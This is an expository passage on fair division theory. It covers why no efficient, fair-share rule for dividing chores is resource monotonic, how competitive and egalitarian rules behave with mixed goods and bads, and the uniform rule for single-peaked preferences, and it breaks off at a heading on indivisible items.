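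Moulin found that when goods are close enough substitutes, the Shapley value also meets the fair share guarantee, a solidarity requirement for changes in the number of people, and a "stand alone" test, which says that no group may get more total welfare than it could have achieved with all the goods to itself. When goods are not close enough substitutes, he found that these requirements and resource monotonicity are largely incompatible for efficient rules, even though people can compensate each other in money.

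## Bads: no efficient rule that guarantees fair shares is resource monotonic

With additive utilities, the competitive rule for goods is efficient, guarantees fair shares and is resource monotonic, but no single-valued rule for bads has all three properties. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove this for two or more agents and two or more bads in their paper on mixtures of goods and bads. Both versions of *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* state the theorem only for three or more agents, but the proof given there starts from two, so the theorem also holds for two.

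### The proof

The proof uses the example with two chores, $a$ and $b$. Agent 1 has a disutility of 1 for a unit of $a$ and 4 for a unit of $b$, and agent 2 has the reverse. Suppose a rule is efficient, guarantees fair shares and is resource monotonic.

1. With one unit of each chore, agent 1 could do all of $a$ and agent 2 all of $b$, with disutilities (1, 1). An efficient rule therefore cannot leave both agents above 1. Say that agent 1 bears at most 1. If it is agent 2 instead, the same argument works with the agents and the chores swapped.
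2. Cut $a$ to a ninth of a unit. Doing everything would now give agent 2 a disutility of 4/9 + 1 = 13/9, so agent 2's fair share is 13/18. This is the most that the rule may ask of agent 2.
3. Agent 2 can therefore do at most 13/18 of $b$. Agent 1 has to do at least the remaining 5/18, which is a disutility of 4 × 5/18 = 10/9.
4. Agent 1 bore at most 1 before the cut and bears at least 10/9 after it, so the rule is not resource monotonic.

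The argument uses efficiency only for the full pile. If the division of the smaller pile is efficient too, agent 1 also does the remaining ninth of $a$, and so bears at least 11/9. If agent 2 did any of that ninth, agent 1 would still be doing some $b$, and both would gain by trading.

Any amount of $a$ below an eighth, not just a ninth, leads to the same contradiction. The contradiction is even clearer when $a$ is removed completely. Fair shares then force the agents to split $b$ equally, so agent 1 bears 2. Keeping a little of $a$ shows that the problem does not depend on reducing the pile to a single chore.

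In this symmetric example, removing a chore leads to a contradiction only if each agent finds one chore more than twice as burdensome as the other. With a ratio of 1.5, for instance, half of $b$ would give agent 1 a disutility of 0.75, which is less than 1.

A rule that allows several outcomes also fails, even under the weaker definition of resource monotonicity, which lets whoever is in charge pick a suitable outcome. In every outcome the rule allows for the full pile, some agent bears at most 1. If that agent's preferred chore then shrinks to a ninth, every division that respects fair shares leaves the agent worse off.

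To cover more agents, Bogomolnaia and colleagues replace each agent with a group. With four flatmates, for example, two have disutilities of 1 for $a$ and 10 for $b$, and the other two have the reverse. In an efficient division, either nobody in the first pair does any $b$ or nobody in the second pair does any $a$, since otherwise one flatmate from each pair could trade and both would be better off. One pair, say the first, therefore has a total disutility of at most 1.

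Now $a$ shrinks to a twentieth of its original size. Each member of the second pair has a fair share of 3/8, so together they do at most three quarters of $b$. The first pair must do at least a quarter of $b$, with a total disutility of at least 2.5, so at least one of them is worse off. For an odd number of agents, the two groups differ in size by one. Adding bads that cause everyone very little disutility extends the result to more than two bads.

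### Who benefits when a chore shrinks

The same numbers create no conflict when the items are goods. If $a$ grows from a ninth of a unit to a whole unit, agent 1's fair share rises by 4/9 and agent 2's by 16/9. If $a$ is a chore and shrinks from a whole unit to a ninth, the fair shares fall by the same amounts. Goods and chores differ in how a rule can adjust to these changes.

When $a$ is a good, the extra 8/9 of a unit can go to agent 2, whose fair share rises most. Agent 2 values it at 32/9, twice what is needed to cover the rise. Agent 1 needs none of it, because the competitive rule already gave agent 1 about 2.89, more than the new fair share of 2.5.

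When $a$ is a chore, agent 2's fair share again changes most, because agent 2 hates $a$. For the same reason, agent 2 was not doing any of $a$, so the reduction benefits only agent 1, whose burden falls from 1 to 1/9. Agent 2 still bears 1 but is now entitled to bear no more than 13/18. The only way to relieve agent 2 is to give some of $b$ to agent 1. Giving agent 1 the required 5/18 of $b$ adds 10/9 to agent 1's burden, which is more than the 8/9 removed by the reduction.

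More generally, when a new good arrives, everyone can keep their old share and take an equal part of the new good. Each agent's utility then rises by exactly as much as their fair share does, so anyone who had a fair share before still has one, and nobody loses. If the result is inefficient, the agents can then trade.

The counterpart for bads would relieve each of the $n$ agents of $1/n$ of the chore that disappears, which is impossible for anyone who was doing less than that. In the example, agent 2 would have to do $-4/9$ of a unit of $a$.

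### How the competitive rule jumps

With one unit of each chore, the competitive rule allows three outcomes. One has disutilities (1, 1). In the second, the agents share $a$ and agent 2 also does all of $b$, with disutilities (5/8, 5/2). In the third, they share $b$ and agent 1 also does all of $a$, with disutilities (5/2, 5/8). The next table shows how each outcome changes as $a$ shrinks and $b$ stays fixed.

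| Units of $a$ | Nothing shared | They share $a$ | They share $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.63, 2.50 | 2.50, 0.63 |
| 1/2 | 0.50, 1 | 0.38, 1.50 | 2.25, 0.56 |
| 1/4 | 0.25, 1 | 0.25, 1 | 2.13, 0.53 |
| 1/9 | – | – | 2.06, 0.51 |

Within each column, neither agent's disutility rises as $a$ shrinks, but two of the columns end before $a$ reaches zero. If the agents start at (1, 1), they can continue without sharing either chore until only a quarter of a unit of $a$ is left. Below that, the only competitive outcome has them share $b$, and agent 1's disutility jumps from 0.25 to about 2.1.

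This jump comes from the wages. While each agent does a single chore, each chore has to pay 1 in total, however little of it there is. Once $a$ is below a quarter of a unit, doing all of it would bother even agent 2 less than doing $b$, so agent 2 would prefer $a$ at these wages. The wage for $a$ must therefore fall, so agent 1 can no longer earn 1 from $a$ alone.

But agent 1 takes on some of $b$ only if a unit of $b$ pays four times as much as a unit of $a$. When only a quarter of a unit of $a$ is left, the total pay for $a$ therefore drops from 1 to about 0.12, and agent 1 has to earn the other 0.88 by doing almost half of $b$.

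The product of the disutilities offers another way to see the jump. For goods, the competitive rule maximises the product of utilities. For bads, maximising the product of disutilities over all divisions would perversely give people the work they dislike most, and minimising it would let someone do nothing. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the competitive outcomes are instead the critical points of the product, which include local peaks and local low points, among efficient outcomes that give everyone some burden.

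In the example, as agent 1's share of the work grows from nothing to everything, with the division kept efficient, the product rises from zero to 25/16 at (5/8, 5/2), falls to 1 at (1, 1), rises to 25/16 again at (5/2, 5/8), and returns to zero. As $a$ shrinks, the first peak and the low point move towards each other, and they merge and vanish when $a$ reaches a quarter of a unit. A rule that had been choosing either of them then has to jump to the other peak.

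### No choice among the outcomes avoids the problem

Always choosing the outcome in which the agents share $b$ avoids this jump but causes another. Both agents' disutilities fall steadily as $a$ shrinks. If $b$ shrinks instead, that outcome disappears when less than a quarter of a unit of $b$ is left, and agent 2's disutility jumps from 0.25 to about 2.1.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the efficient outcome with the highest product of disutilities, which is always competitive and almost always unique. It is not unique in this example, where two outcomes tie when there is one unit of each chore. With slightly more than a unit of $a$, the rule selects the outcome in which the agents share $a$, and agent 1 bears a disutility of about 0.63. With slightly less, it selects the one in which they share $b$, and agent 1's disutility is about 2.5, roughly four times as high even though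 there is less work to do.

With two agents, a rule can also pick the middle outcome when the outcomes are ordered by agent 1's burden. Here the agents share nothing in that outcome, so agent 1's burden still jumps at a quarter of a unit.

If an efficient rule's outcome jumps as the pile changes, the jump hurts someone. The outcomes just before and just after the jump are both efficient for nearly the same pile, so one agent can gain only if another loses. The outcome of an efficient, resource monotonic rule must therefore change gradually with the pile.

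The number of outcomes can be much larger than three. With two agents and $m$ bads there can be up to $2m-1$, and with $n$ agents and two bads up to $2n-1$. The number can grow exponentially when there are many agents and many bads. Bogomolnaia and colleagues describe a family of examples that includes one with six agents and five chores. Each of the first five agents has a different chore that they mind less than the others, and the sixth minds all five equally. This example has 31 competitive outcomes with different disutilities, and the sixth agent's total work ranges from half a chore to five sixths of one.

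Rules other than the competitive one also have these jumps. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that with at least two bads and four agents, no single-valued rule can be efficient, envy-free and continuous. A rule is continuous if a tiny change in the agents' disutilities cannot cause a large change in anyone's burden.

The obstacle is that efficient, envy-free divisions can form several separate clusters. For example, suppose two agents have disutilities (1, 4) for two chores and two others have (4, 1). The efficient, envy-free divisions then lie on one unbroken path. If one agent in each pair finds their worse chore very slightly less burdensome, these divisions split into three separate clusters. A rule cannot move gradually from one cluster to another without creating envy or inefficiency.

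### The egalitarian rule fails without a jump

For bads, the egalitarian rule always gives a single outcome in terms of welfare, and that outcome changes gradually. The rule is still not resource monotonic, so continuity is not enough to guarantee resource monotonicity.

With the full pile, both agents bear 1 out of the 5 they would bear by doing everything. When $a$ shrinks to a ninth, doing everything would be a disutility of 37/9 for agent 1 and 13/9 for agent 2. If agent 2 does a fraction $y$ of $b$ and agent 1 does the rest of the work, the fractions are equal when

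$$\frac{\frac19 + 4(1-y)}{37/9} = \frac{y}{13/9}.$$

This gives $y \approx 0.60$, so agent 2's burden falls from 1 to 0.60 while agent 1's rises from 1 to about 1.71.

Agent 1's burden rises from the start, reaching 1.23 when half of $a$ is gone and 1.47 when three quarters is gone. Each reduction in $a$ lowers agent 2's total by more than agent 1's, so agent 2's unchanged work becomes a larger fraction of that total. The rule then moves some of $b$ to agent 1 to make the fractions equal again.

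With two agents, the egalitarian rule is resource monotonic for goods because agent 2 could take all of a new good while both agents kept their old shares. Removing a chore that agent 2 was not doing could not help agent 2 in this way, so the rule is not resource monotonic for bads, even with two agents.

### Treating a bad as an exemption

The results for goods do not apply here, even though a bad can be restated as the good of being exempt from it, because nobody can use more than one of the $n-1$ exemptions from each chore. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that such limits are known to allow many more competitive outcomes.

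With two agents and one unit of each chore, the limit on exemptions has no effect, because there is only one exemption from each chore to take. Agent 1 can take the exemption from $b$ and agent 2 the exemption from $a$, just as they would divide two heirlooms.

The limit matters once $a$ shrinks. Only a ninth of the original unit still needs doing, so the two agents together have 17/9 exemptions from it. Agent 2 already has a full exemption, so the additional 8/9 can go only to agent 1. If exemptions were ordinary goods, all 17/9 could go to agent 2, who values them most, but here that would mean agent 2 doing minus 8/9 of a unit of $a$.

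With three or more agents, the limit matters even before anything shrinks. For example, if three flatmates have two exemptions from the ironing to share, the one who hates ironing most can use only one.

One can still apply the product rule for goods to what people save by not doing all the chores. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule of this kind. The paper is mainly about decisions that impose costs on everyone at once, such as where to put a landfill, but dividing chores is a special case. An agent's saving in an outcome is their cost in the worst possible outcome minus their cost in this one, and the rule maximises the product of these savings.

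For chores, the worst outcome is doing everything. If $T_i$ is agent $i$'s disutility from the whole pile, the rule maximises

$$(T_1 - U_1)\times(T_2 - U_2)\times\dots\times(T_n - U_n).$$

Cookson and colleagues show that the rule guarantees each agent at least $1/n$ of the saving they would make by doing nothing. With two agents, each bears at most their fair share, half of the total. With three, an agent might bear up to two thirds of the total, when a fair share is one third. They find that the rule can break the fair share guarantee for chores, even though the guarantee can always be met. For example, a lottery that gives all the work to one randomly chosen agent meets it on average.

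A small case shows how the rule breaks the guarantee.

| | chore $a$ | chore $b$ | fair share | burden under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| agent 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| agent 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.67 | 2 |

Agent 3 does all of $a$ and the other two share $b$. The savings are 4.5, 4.5 and 3, with a product of about 61. To bring agent 3 down to a fair share, agents 1 and 2 would each have to do a twelfth of $a$. That would lower the product to about 58, so the rule leaves agent 3 with too much work.

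With two agents the rule does guarantee fair shares and is efficient, so the theorem implies that it cannot be resource monotonic. In the original example, it exempts each agent from the items that the competitive rule for goods would have given them. With a ninth of $a$ left, agent 1 bears 11/9, or about 1.22, and agent 2 bears 13/18, exactly their fair share. There is no jump, but agent 1 is still worse off than with the full pile. The burden of 11/9 is the lowest agent 1 can have in any efficient division that respects agent 2's fair share.

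The resource monotonicity of the goods rule does not help here because it applies to savings, not burdens. When $a$ shrinks, there is less work to be exempt from, so by the result for goods, nobody's saving increases. Agent 1's saving falls from 4 to 26/9, a drop of 10/9. But the total work falls by only 8/9 for agent 1, so agent 1's burden rises.

### What each way out costs

A rule for bads can have at most two of efficiency, the fair share guarantee and resource monotonicity. The table shows the disutilities of agents 1 and 2 under each rule, both for the full pile and when only a ninth of $a$ is left. For the competitive rule, the starting outcome is the one in which the agents share no bad.

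| Rule | Full pile | A ninth of $a$ | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2.50, 2.50 | 2.06, 0.72 | efficiency |
| Fixed-reference egalitarian | 1, 1 | 0.82, 0.82 | fair shares |
| Competitive | 1, 1 | 2.06, 0.51 | resource monotonicity |
| Egalitarian | 1, 1 | 1.71, 0.60 | resource monotonicity |
| Product of savings | 1, 1 | 1.22, 0.72 | resource monotonicity |

Equal split guarantees fair shares and is resource monotonic, but it is far from efficient. When all the bads are present, each agent bears two and a half times as much as necessary. When only a ninth of $a$ is left, agent 1 could bear 1.22 instead of 2.06 without adding to agent 2's burden.

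If the reference bundle of the fixed-reference egalitarian rule is one unit of each chore, it has a disutility of 5 for both agents, so the rule simply equalises their disutilities. With a ninth of $a$ left, agent 1 does all of it, and agent 2 does the fraction $y$ of $b$ for which

$$\tfrac19 + 4(1-y) = y.$$

The solution is $y = 37/45$, so each agent bears about 0.82. Both are better off than with the full pile, but agent 2 bears more than the fair share of 0.72. If all of $a$ disappears, agent 2 does four fifths of $b$, because agent 1 finds $b$ much more burdensome. Agent 2 may well object to doing most of the remaining work merely because they mind it less.

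Changing the reference can give both agents fair shares in one pile but not in another. If the reference contains a ninth of a unit of $a$ and one unit of $b$, the disutilities are about (2.08, 0.73) for the full pile and (1.71, 0.60) after $a$ shrinks to a ninth. Both agents gain and are at least as well off as with a fair share. But if $b$ shrinks to a ninth instead, agent 1's disutility is about 0.94, above the fair-share level of 0.72.

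Weakening the guarantee does not remove the conflict. Suppose a rule guarantees only that neither of two agents bears more than 90 per cent of their disutility from the whole pile. Each agent prefers a different chore, with disutility 1 for that chore and 11 for the other. In an efficient division of both chores, one agent bears at most 1. If that agent's preferred chore disappears, the other agent does at most 90 per cent of the remaining chore. The first agent must then do at least a tenth of it and bears at least 1.1, which is more than before even though there is less work. More extreme preferences rule out any cap below 100 per cent in the same way, and a cap of 100 per cent guarantees nothing.

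If a group gives up resource monotonicity instead, it still has to choose among rules that fail in different ways. Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider the egalitarian rule more practical for bads than the competitive one, because it gives a single outcome in terms of welfare, is easier to compute and avoids jumps. But the competitive rule never creates envy. In the example, the egalitarian rule hurts agent 1 as soon as $a$ begins to shrink, while the competitive outcome in which the agents share nothing benefits agent 1 until three quarters of $a$ is gone.

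The conflict disappears when there is nothing to gain from trading chores. With a single bad, every division is efficient, so an equal split meets all the requirements. The same is true with several bads if everyone's disutilities are in the same proportions, for example if all the flatmates find cleaning twice as tiresome as cooking. There is also no conflict if each chore can go to someone who does not mind it at all, because then nobody bears any burden.

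## Items that are good only for some people or only up to a point

Many divisions involve both goods and bads. *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) mentions estates that include a heavily mortgaged house, and managers who "sweeten" a list of onerous tasks by adding something pleasant. People may also disagree about an item, as when some teachers love a class that others hate. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores* (2026) calls an item an objective good if nobody dislikes it, an objective chore if everybody does, and a subjective good if at least one person doesn't dislike it.

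### When people disagree about an item

For Bogomolnaia and colleagues, an improvement must add something nobody dislikes or remove something nobody likes. If Alice likes a dog and Bob dislikes it, neither adding nor removing the dog is an improvement, so resource monotonicity requires nothing in either case. This fits the common-ownership argument. Adding the dog makes a half share of all the items more valuable to Alice and less valuable to Bob, so common ownership is no reason for their welfare to move in the same direction.

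Adding the dog can still benefit both of them. Suppose they already own a painting worth 6 to each, and the dog is worth 4 to Alice and −3 to Bob. Splitting both items equally raises Alice's utility from 3 to 5 but lowers Bob's from 3 to 1.5. The competitive rule gives Alice the whole dog and moves a third of the painting from her to Bob, which raises both utilities from 3 to 5.

How much Bob dislikes the dog doesn't affect this result. Under the competitive rule, nothing changes if someone lowers their value for an item they don't receive, a property that Bogomolnaia and colleagues call independence of lost bids. The outcome is therefore the same as if Bob were indifferent to the dog, which would make it an item that nobody dislikes. So wherever the competitive rule is resource monotonic for items that nobody dislikes, adding an item that at least one person likes makes nobody worse off.

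### Good news for everyone or bad news for everyone

A utility of zero means being as well off as with nothing to divide. If a pile contains only goods, nobody ends up below zero, and if it contains only bads, nobody ends up above it. With a mixed pile, some people could end up glad that it exists and others sorry. Bogomolnaia and colleagues distinguish three types of problem:

- A problem is positive if some division puts everyone who likes at least one of the items above zero and leaves everyone else at zero.
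- A problem is null if it is possible to keep everyone from falling below zero, but only by leaving everyone at exactly zero.
- A problem is negative if every division leaves someone below zero.

They illustrate the types with two chores, $a$ and $b$, and a third item $c$ whose value $\lambda$ varies.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | −1 | −3 | $\lambda$ |
| agent 2 | −2 | −1 | $\lambda$ |

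The chores reduce total utility least when agent 1 does $a$ and agent 2 does $b$, and each then loses 1 unit of utility. Item $c$ adds $\lambda$ to the total whoever gets it, so the two utilities add up to at most $\lambda - 2$. If $\lambda$ is above 2, the agents can split $c$ equally and both have positive utility, so the problem is positive. If $\lambda$ is 2, the problem is null, and if $\lambda$ is below 2, it is negative.

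Bogomolnaia and colleagues apply the competitive rule to a mixed pile by giving goods positive prices and bads negative ones, so that taking on a bad earns money. Everyone has the same budget, which is 1 in a positive problem, 0 in a null one and −1 in a negative one. When $\lambda = 4$, for example, $c$ costs 4 and each chore pays 1. Each agent spends 2 on half of $c$ and earns 1 by doing the chore they mind less, which uses up their budget of 1.

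Their main theorem is that the competitive rule never leaves one person above zero and another below it. The reason is that everyone has the same budget:

1. With a budget of 1, anyone can choose to take nothing, so nobody ends up below zero. Anyone who likes an item can afford some of it, and so ends up above zero.
2. With a budget of −1, everyone has to earn money by taking on bads. Suppose someone could do this and still have a positive utility. Two copies of the same bundle would be better still, and would earn even more. There would be no limit to how much this person wanted, so the prices could not be competitive.
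3. A utility of exactly zero is impossible with a budget of −1 too. Someone who likes an item could take two copies of the bundle and spend the extra earnings on that item. Someone who likes nothing in the pile can't earn money without taking on something they dislike.

With a budget of 0, the same reasoning puts everyone at exactly zero. The next table shows all the competitive outcomes in the example.

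| $\lambda$ | Type | Utilities of agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | positive | (1, 1) |
| 3 | positive | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | null | (0, 0) |
| 1 | negative | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 0 | negative | (−0.75, −1.5), (−1, −1) or (−2, −0.67) |
| −1 | negative | (−1, −2), (−1.5, −1.5), (−2, −1) or (−2.5, −0.83) |
| −2 | negative | (−2, −2) or (−3, −1) |
| −3 | negative | (−2.5, −2.5) |

In a positive problem, the competitive rule maximises the product of the utilities of those who like at least one item, so each person's utility is uniquely determined, as with goods. In a negative problem, the rule can have several outcomes, as with bads.

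### Where the competitive rule stays monotonic

One can also read $\lambda$ as the number of units of a good worth 1 to each agent or, when $\lambda$ is negative, read $|\lambda|$ as the number of units of a bad. Each step up the table then improves the pile.

The competitive rule is resource monotonic in positive problems. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that the proof for goods extends easily to adding a good to an already positive problem.

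An improvement can also turn a negative problem into a null or positive one. This helps everyone, because the competitive rule puts every agent below zero before the change and none below zero after it. An improvement never turns a positive problem into a negative one, because the agents could keep their old division, minus any removed bads, and give any new items to agents who don't mind them.

In negative problems, which include every division of bads alone, no efficient rule that guarantees fair shares can be resource monotonic. The example shows a failure if the agents always choose the competitive outcome with the highest product of disutilities. At $\lambda = -1$, this gives (−1.5, −1.5), with agent 1 doing $a$ and half of $c$. If chore $c$ then disappears, it gives (−2, −0.67), with agent 1 doing $a$ and a third of $b$, so agent 1 is worse off although there is less work. Adding a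 good worth 1 to each agent then raises both to −0.5.

### Egalitarian rules for mixed piles

The egalitarian rule compares each agent's utility with what the whole pile would be worth to them. This stops making sense if the whole pile is worth having for one agent and a burden for another, as in an example from the 2016 paper:

| | $a$ | $b$ | whole pile | fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
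| agent 2 | 1 | −5 | −4 | −2 |

A larger fraction of the whole pile's value would be better for agent 1 and worse for agent 2. Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore measure each agent's gain over their fair share as a fraction of the largest gain that agent could make. With only goods or only bads, this amounts to the egalitarian rule described earlier.

In this example, each agent could gain at most 3, so the rule gives both the same gain. Agent 1 gets all of $a$ and does six sevenths of $b$, while agent 2 does the rest of $b$. Their utilities are about 2.29 and −0.71, so agent 2 would be better off without the pile. The competitive rule gives agent 1 all of $b$ and three quarters of $a$, and agent 2 the rest of $a$, with utilities of 1 and 0.25. Both are better off than they would be without the pile, but agent 1 gets only its fair share.

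Which result seems fairer depends on the starting point. If the agents already own the pile and can't get rid of it, a fair share is a natural benchmark, and the egalitarian rule gives both the same gain over that share. If they are deciding whether to accept the pile, zero is the natural benchmark, and only the competitive rule gives both a reason to accept.

The egalitarian approach can also conflict with efficiency. Pazner and Schmeidler's original idea was that everyone should find their share exactly as good as some common bundle. Suppose there is one unit each of $a$ and $b$, with utilities

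$$U_1 = a - 2b, \qquad U_2 = -2a + b.$$

Each agent likes one item and dislikes the other, so the only efficient division gives $a$ to agent 1 and $b$ to agent 2, with utilities (1, 1). If both were indifferent between their share and a common bundle with amounts $y_a$ and $y_b$, their utilities would add up to

$$(y_a - 2y_b) + (-2y_a + y_b) = -(y_a + y_b).$$

Anything that pleases one agent displeases the other more, so the two agents' utilities from a common bundle never add up to more than zero. Their utilities in the efficient division add up to 2, so no common bundle is as good for both of them as what they get in that division.

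Bogomolnaia and colleagues describe another egalitarian rule that avoids both flaws. In a positive problem, it gives everyone who likes at least one item the same fraction of the highest utility they could get. In a negative problem, it gives everyone the same fraction of the lowest utility they could get. This rule is efficient and never gives some people positive utility and others negative utility. But when everyone likes every good at least a little, it is the same as the egalitarian rule, which is not resource monotonic with three agents.

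### When people want a certain amount and no more

Some items are good up to a point and bad beyond it. Bogomolnaia and colleagues mention hours of babysitting. Suppose two grandparents look after a child, and Alice would ideally do 3 hours a week and Bob 5. Each is happier the closer their hours are to their ideal, whether above or below it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Together, the grandparents must cover all the hours because the child can't stay alone.

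With a single resource of this kind, a division is efficient if everyone's amount is on the same side of their ideal. If Alice had too many hours and Bob too few, both would gain from Bob taking over some of hers. So nobody should get more than their ideal in a shortage, when there are fewer hours than the ideals add up to, or less than their ideal in an excess.

The uniform rule meets this condition by setting one limit for everybody. If $p_i$ is agent $i$'s ideal amount, the agent gets

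$$\min(p_i, k) \ \text{in a shortage}, \qquad \max(p_i, k) \ \text{in an excess},$$

where the number $k$ makes the amounts add up to the total. In a shortage, $k$ is a cap, and those who want less than the cap get their ideal. In an excess, $k$ is a minimum, and those who want more than the minimum get their ideal. Thomson (2014), in *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences*, describes how the amounts change as the total grows. For Alice and Bob:

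| Total hours | Alice (ideal 3) | Bob (ideal 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 |

They share the hours equally until Alice has her 3. Bob then gets all the additional hours until he has 5. Once there are more than 8 hours, Alice gets the extra ones until she also has 5, and they share any further hours equally.

Under the uniform rule, nobody envies anyone else. In a shortage, everyone who gets less than their ideal gets the same amount, and nobody gets more than that. The rule also guarantees fair shares, because this cap is never below an equal share of the hours. Those who want less than an equal share get what they want, and the others get at least an equal share without exceeding their ideal. In an excess, the same reasoning applies in reverse.

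### Crossing from shortage to excess

More hours can be good or bad, so it makes no sense to require that nobody lose when the total grows. Thomson instead bases resource monotonicity here on the general idea of solidarity, which requires that a change in the total make either nobody worse off or nobody better off.

Going from 6 hours to 8 hurts nobody, because Alice keeps her ideal and Bob reaches his. Adding 4 more hours can't make either better off, because both are already at their ideals. But suppose the total goes straight from 6 to 12, and each grandparent cares only about how far they are from their ideal. Alice is worse off because she goes from her ideal of 3 hours to 3 hours too many, while Bob is better off because he goes from 2 hours too few to 1 too many.

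Every rule that guarantees fair shares runs into this kind of conflict, even an inefficient one. With 6 hours, an equal share of 3 is exactly what Alice wants, so she must get 3, which leaves 3 for Bob. With 10 hours, an equal share of 5 is exactly what Bob wants, so both must get 5. Going from 6 to 10 hours therefore hurts Alice and helps Bob under any such rule. Thomson reports that no envy-free rule can satisfy the full requirement either.

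Without these fairness conditions, a rule could keep both grandparents equally far from their ideals, giving them 2 and 4 hours when the total is 6, and 5 and 7 when it is 12. They would then always gain or lose together as the total changes between 2 and 14 hours. But when the total is 6, Alice gets only 2 hours, even though half the total would be exactly right for her.

The conflict also depends on the requirement that the grandparents cover every hour. If they could cancel the hours they didn't want, they would do 3 and 5 hours, and nobody would be worse off when the total rose from 6 to 12.

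The conflict arises because Alice has enough before Bob does. Under the competitive rule for mixtures of goods and bads, by contrast, everyone switches from a loss to a gain at the same time, so the switch hurts nobody.

Thomson (1994), in *Resource-monotonic solutions to the problem of fair division when preferences are single-peaked*, therefore requires everyone to gain or lose together only when the change does not turn a shortage into an excess or the reverse. This condition, called one-sided resource monotonicity, applies when the total stays on the same side of the sum of the ideals, here 8 hours. The uniform rule satisfies it because nobody's hours fall when the total rises. Extra hours move nobody further from their ideal in a shortage and nobody closer to it in an excess.

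### Why only the uniform rule qualifies

Thomson proved that the uniform rule is the only single-valued rule that is efficient, envy-free and one-sided resource monotonic, provided that for each person some large amount is as bad as getting nothing.

To illustrate the proof for a shortage, suppose a rule gives Alice 2 of the 6 hours and Bob 4. This division is efficient, and Alice doesn't envy Bob, because 2 and 4 hours are equally far from her ideal of 3.

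1. Reduce the total gradually to zero. At least one person's hours must fall, which makes that person worse off. One-sided monotonicity then implies that nobody gains, so nobody's hours rise.
2. Since nobody's hours rise, Bob's can't fall by more than the total does. They therefore fall without jumps, from 4 to zero.
3. At some point Bob has 3 hours. Alice still has at most 2, so she envies him, and the rule is not envy-free.

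The same happens with any other departure from the uniform rule in a shortage. Someone who gets less than their ideal amount must have less than someone else, and can avoid envy only if the other person's share is far more than the first person would want. As the total shrinks, that larger share has to pass through the range that the first person would prefer to their own.

The condition about large amounts matters only in an excess, because in a shortage the uniform rule is the only one that satisfies all the other conditions. Suppose there is an excess of hours, Carl wants none, and Dana would rather do any number of hours than none. A rule that lets Dana do all of them could satisfy all the other conditions, because she would never envy Carl, however many hours she did.

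No envy is important to this result. With three or more people, many other efficient rules guarantee fair shares and are one-sided resource monotonic.

The uniform rule also gives people no reason to lie about their ideals. With 7 hours, Alice gets 3 and Bob 4, and he would still get 4 if he claimed to want 10. If they shared the hours in proportion to their ideals instead, Bob would get about 4.4, and could get his ideal 5 by claiming to want 7.5. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that the uniform rule is the only efficient rule that ignores people's names and never rewards lying. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) rules out only obvious lies, but still singles out the uniform rule by adding two conditions: people whose ideal is an equal share get exactly that, and if some people leave with their shares, everyone else's shares stay the same when the rule divides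 what remains.

### Limits on who can have how much

The distinction between shortage and excess can stop applying when there are further restrictions on the division. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, discusses an example by Moulin in which four partners divide 100 shares and no two may together hold more than 66. Their ideal holdings of 10, 15, 35 and 40 add up to exactly 100, but the last two partners would together hold 75, which is over the limit.

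Holdings of 17, 17, 30 and 36 are efficient, even though the first two partners have more than they want and the last two have less. Giving the last two more would break the limit, and the first two can't hold less without someone else holding more. This is neither a clear shortage nor a clear excess, so one-sided monotonicity has no obvious meaning.

Chen studies a rule for such cases that starts from an equal division and moves everyone towards their ideal, keeping the movements as equal as the limits allow. In this example, the rule moves each partner by 8 shares, from 25 each to 17, 17, 33 and 33. Without joint limits, it is the same as the uniform rule. Chen proves that for two to six people, it is the only efficient rule that treats people symmetrically and never rewards lying. Whether this is true for larger groups is an open question.

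Preferences can also have more than one peak. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, describe farmers who lose a subsidy if their water allocation falls within a certain range. A farmer may then prefer slightly less or slightly more water to an amount within that range. Extra water can hurt a farmer who still has less than the ideal amount, while helping a neighbour who is also short. Arribillaga and Bonifacio prove that, for such preferences, no efficient rule can both guarantee fair shares and never reward lying.

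## Items that cannot be split

Some items are useful only when they are whole. Moulin gives an example with tennis rackets. Alice likes hitting balls against a wall, so she enjoys any time she has a racket. Bob and Carl only enjoy playing against someone, which takes two rackets. If the three of them own one racket, Alice may as well have it all the time. If they get a second, the egalitarian rule has each pair play for a third of the time. Each person then has a racket two thirds of the time, so Alice is worse off than when they owned only one.

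Alice could have kept her racket while Bob and Carl took turns as her opponent, but Bob and Carl would then each have played only half the time. The egalitarian rule makes the lowest utility as high as possible, so all three play two-thirds of the time instead. Maximising the product of the utilities gives the same result, because ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ is about 0.30 and 1 × ½ × ½ is only 0.25.

Alice, Bob and Carl can share the rackets over time, but parties in a coalition government can't rotate the finance ministry every week. In the rest of this section, each item goes to a single agent, and utilities are additive unless stated otherwise.

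### Weaker tests of fairness

If two heirs both want a clock and there is nothing else to divide, one of them gets nothing. No rule that hands out the clock can guarantee fair shares or prevent envy, so researchers use weaker tests of fairness.

The most common relaxation of envy-freeness is envy-freeness up to one item, or EF1. With goods, an agent may envy another only if removing some single good from the other's share would end the envy. Giving the clock to one heir passes this test, because if the clock were removed, the other heir would have nothing to envy.

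Another test uses the maximin share, which is the most an agent can secure by sorting the goods into $n$ bundles, one for each agent, and then receiving the bundle they like least. If one of two heirs values the goods at 6, 1 and 1, that heir's maximin share is 2, although half of the total is 4. With values of 3, 3, 2 and 2, the share is 5, exactly half. Two agents can always both get their maximin shares, since one can make the bundles and the other can choose. With three or more agents this is sometimes impossible, but it is always possible if they all value the goods alike.

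### Taking turns

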